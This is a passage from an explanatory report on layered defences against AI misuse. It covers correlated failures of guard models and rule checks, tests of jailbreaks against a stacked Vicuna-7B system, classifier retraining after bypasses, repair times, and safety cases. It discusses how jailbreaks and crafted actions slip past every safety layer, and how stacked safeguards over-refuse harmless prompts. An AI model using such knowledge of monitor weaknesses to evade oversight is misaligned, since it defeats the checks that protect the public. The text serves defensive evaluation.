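Here p1 and p2 are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 when they are unrelated. For two checks that each miss 10%, the chance that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.2 raises it from 1% to 2.8%.

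Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks missed the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each | Joint misses expected if unrelated | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
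| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' failures. Choosing a judge from a different company made little difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern on general test questions. Models from different makers often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. An operator who buys the two best guard models on the market may therefore gain less from the second model than its test scores suggest.

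Pairing the judges with the rules worked much better, probably because the rules match text and don't interpret it. But seven joint misses are too few to prove that the rules' errors are unrelated to the judges'. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a set of cases they weren't written for, mostly about cloud services. Yang didn't test attackers who adapt to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

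Improving one check doesn't always improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell by about a fifth. But the judges had already caught every extra action that mattered, so adding the new rules to any group of three judges didn't stop any more actions.

How well a check works can also depend on the people who review the actions it refers to them. One judge often referred an action to a human instead of deciding. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if the reviewer stopped everything it referred, but 9.8% if the reviewer stopped none of it.

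### When the layers run as one system

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, and attacked them separately and then together. One safeguard, a guard model, alone cut attack success from 74% to 3%. Adding the other six reduced it only to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With all six safeguards in place, the system refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, compared with 26% for the guard model alone and 8% for the unprotected model. Of the 100 prompts, it refused 23 that no safeguard refused on its own. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which affected what the other components did.

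Testing the parts separately also made the system look safer than it was. With the guard model left out, the separate results suggested that 47% of the harmful requests would get past all six remaining safeguards, but 57% did.

The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but they didn't necessarily share a design flaw. Two runs of the same attack against the unprotected model also succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Some requests are easier to get answered, so an operator may gain more by strengthening the existing checks on those requests than by adding a check with a different design.

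These results come from small, old models, and they vary with the type of attack. Under a second type, the guard model let through 19% instead of 3%. The general warning still applies to newer systems, because attacking the assembled system is the only way to measure its joint miss rate.

*SAGE* (2026) adds a limit that comes from shared causes. Suppose there is a probability γ that something disables every layer at once, such as a software error that sends traffic around them all. If the layers otherwise fail independently, with miss rates ε1 to εn, then

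joint miss rate ≤ γ + ε1 × ε2 × … × εn

If γ is 0.5% and each layer misses 10%, the bound is 1.5% for two layers and 0.6% for three. Even 100 layers would only lower it to 0.5%, so after the third layer the operator should work on the shared cause rather than add more layers.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough to give real assurance. One encouraging sign is that Anthropic's probe and its text classifier make different mistakes. Account monitoring may be even more independent because it uses an account's history, which live checks lack, but neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this.

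### Repairing a bypass

When a bypass gets through every layer, the operator can still limit the damage by finding and closing it quickly. The repair usually starts with a report from a red-teamer or a flag from monitoring. Staff confirm the bypass, and a language model writes many variations on it. Developers retrain the classifier on these variations, mixed with harmless text, and test it on new attacks and on harmless traffic before deploying it. They include harmless traffic because the easiest way to stop a new trick is to block everything that looks like it, including harmless requests.

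*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a guard can be retrained to block jailbreaks from very few examples. The researchers took one successful attack from each of six jailbreak methods and had a language model write about 1,000 variations per method, aimed at different harmful goals. After they retrained a guard on these variations, the success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same six methods and more than 15-fold for altered methods that the guard had not been trained on.

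Across the original and altered methods, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the variations. Text-matching rules written by a language model also worked well against the original methods but much worse against altered ones.

After retraining, the guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. The increase may be larger on other prompts, because the test prompts came from WildChat, which also supplied harmless examples for the training. The experiment also assumed that somebody would recognise each successful jailbreak afterwards, which is what monitoring is for.

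The models in that test are long out of date, but Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming of its own classifiers. It trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half, where attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. False positives on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. In May 2025, Anthropic gave these times for a repair:

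| Part of the repair | Time |
|---|---|
| Training a new classifier | 30–40 minutes |
| Evaluating it | 1–2 hours |
| Deploying it | Sometimes days |
| Adjusting classifiers, overall | Often 1–10 days |
| Building a new kind of defence for a fundamental weakness | Weeks to months |

The 2026 suspension of Fable 5 is a rough comparison. Within 18 days of the government's order, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique, but that period included work with the government, and Anthropic hasn't said how long the repair itself took. Undoing the side effects can take longer. The new classifier flagged more harmless coding, and Axios didn't report a reduction in cybersecurity interventions until 1 September, two months after Fable returned.

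Anthropic now promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how severe they are. It is also forming a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### How much misuse gets through

A simple model shows why repair time matters as much as the strength of the layer:

expected misuse = bypasses found per year × days each stays open × people misusing it on an average day

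Misuse, in person-days per year, is the number of bypasses attackers find each year multiplied by the average number of days each stays open and the average number of people using it, so halving any of the three halves the misuse. A stronger layer reduces the number of bypasses attackers find. Red-teaming does too, if the testers find a bypass first and the company fixes it. Monitoring can shorten the time a bypass stays open, and suspending accounts reduces the number of people using it.

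However, bypasses differ. One posted on a public forum attracts many users but is easy for the company to find, while a secret one has few users and may last for months. With invented numbers, the totals might be:

| | Found per year | Days open | People misusing it per day | Person-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bypasses | 12 | 3 | 50 | 1,800 |
| Secret bypasses | 2 | 150 | 2 | 600 |

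If the company repaired public bypasses twice as fast, total misuse would fall from 2,400 person-days to 1,500. Even if it repaired every public bypass instantly, the 600 person-days from secret ones would remain. To reduce those, the company has to find bypasses that would otherwise go unreported, for example by detecting unusual patterns in accounts or rewarding people who report them.

In its May 2025 report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for dangerous weapons to be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year. If 12 appeared each year without overlapping, the company would have to close each one within about three to six days. If each took ten days to close, the slow end of Anthropic's own range of one to ten days, such jailbreaks would be available for 120 days a year, or about 33% of days. The forecast therefore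 depends heavily on people rarely finding these jailbreaks, which was itself a prediction. Anthropic also treats any period when its output classifiers are down and harmful answers get through as similar to a jailbreak being available, but worse.

The harm an open bypass allows depends on how long the attacker needs help. Suppose a weapons project needs 30 days of help and public bypasses are open for 36 days a year, in windows of three days. An attacker who waited for each window would need about ten months. But an attacker who could get a useful plan from one conversation would need only the first window. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid repair inadequate on its own when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage.

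### Making a safety case

These estimates become more useful when a company has to decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for other dangerous technologies, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to AI safeguards.

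The paper's hypothetical company argues that its chatbot won't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a set limit. The main concern is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team records how long it takes to get useful answers to them. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add.

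The company then needs to know whether this delay would stop anyone. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success after someone has spent time t on the project, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards leave the attacker's requests unchanged in this model but make each stage take longer. If an attacker makes Q requests a day without safeguards, and getting around the safeguards for r requests takes a total time E(r), then

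p_with(r / Q + E(r)) = p_without(r / Q)

where p_with and p_without are the chances of success with and without safeguards.

Suppose a project needs 60 requests at one per day and then has a 10% chance of success. Of 100 people who try each year, 30 would keep going for 60 days, so without safeguards there would be about three successes a year. If getting around the safeguards adds 90 days, and only three people would persist for the full 150, the expected number of successes falls to 0.3 a year. The company then subtracts the successes expected if it never released the chatbot, perhaps 0.1 a year, to find that the release adds 0.2.

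Each request may add to the delay, even after an attacker has found a jailbreak. In one of Anthropic's public tests, people who had already obtained seven of eight answers needed at least three more hours for the eighth. A jailbreak that worked immediately on every request would cut the 90 days to almost nothing, and the risk would return towards its original level.

In the safety case, the company therefore promises to keep testing after release and to correct the problem within a month if the estimated risk is heading over the limit. It could do this by improving its safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access to the model. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month was fast enough. But they chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, and they call their calculation a toy model with highly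 uncertain inputs.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers similar ground in five steps. A company states what its safeguards must prevent and who the attackers might be, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all of this is enough. The institute recommends that outsiders gather or review some of the evidence. It also helped write the example safety case, but its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as only one possible approach. A company could instead argue that its model is unable to cause the harm, or it could help society become more resistant to that harm.

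### Evidence and guesses about attackers

The premises of such a case vary greatly in how well anyone can test them.

| Premise | Main support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Users face the same checks that the testers faced | Test prompts sent through every route to the protective layer | Changes since the last test |
| Getting around the checks takes a certain amount of time | Red-teaming | Whether real attackers are more skilled or more patient |
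| Account bans slow attackers down | Monitoring records and attempts by testers to return after a ban | How easily criminals obtain false identities |
| The company will repair new bypasses in time | Monitoring, reports from red-teamers, and past repair times | How many secret bypasses exist |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgement | Whether attackers would take another approach |
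| The estimates of attempts, persistence and damage are high enough | Expert judgement | Nearly everything |

Red-teaming gives useful evidence only if the testers try hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them for success, giving them at least as much information as an attacker would have, and making sure they own no shares in the company. Their hypothetical company also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls low enough for a novice to afford.

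None of this helps with the last two rows of the table. If experts expect 100 attempts a year and there are really 1,000, the true risk is ten times the estimate, however carefully the company tested its classifiers. Companies can use pessimistic numbers, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies.

Anthropic's May 2025 report has much the same structure as a safety case, but the company declined to calculate the risk of catastrophe, arguing that no solid real-world statistics existed for doing so. It instead aimed to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. This approach avoids a misleadingly precise number, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the obstacles are no longer sufficient. Anthropic does commit to reassess the argument at least once a year, and to take corrective action within 30 days if it learns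 of a change that could seriously weaken the argument.

Other developers have also adopted safety cases. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans two kinds of safety case for misuse, one based on a model's lack of dangerous abilities and one based on its safeguards. OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release.

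### Where blocked users go

A safety case for one model can succeed even if refused attackers switch to another, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts most will do. Suppose a protective layer stops 100 would-be attackers and 60 of them switch to a model that is half as useful to them. The layer then prevents about 70% of the harm it appears to prevent. If all 100 switched to an equally useful model, it would prevent none.

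The effect on a safety case depends on what the company uses for comparison. In the earlier example, there would be 0.3 successful attacks a year with the chatbot released and 0.1 without it, so the release added 0.2. If a poorly protected rival raised the 0.1 to 0.25, releasing the same chatbot would add only 0.05, and its safeguards would look more adequate because the rival's were poor. Anthropic's 2025 report avoids this by comparing Anthropic's models with the tools attackers had in 2023. This sets a steadier standard, but it overstates how much harm one company can prevent when other models offer the same help.

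Displacement is especially hard to prevent with downloadable models, because people can run them without a protective layer or monitoring. Sebastian Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). An earlier Kimi model, K2.7, was among the models that could reproduce the findings that led to Fable 5's suspension.

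By Epoch AI's estimate, safeguards may keep a new hacking ability from most attackers for about half a year before a downloadable model offers something similar. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities first, which is the aim of Project Glasswing. But it does little to protect hospital devices or industrial controllers that nobody can update. The benchmark gaps are a poor guide to how long the delay would last for dangerous biology, because neither estimate measures how much a model would help someone make a weapon.
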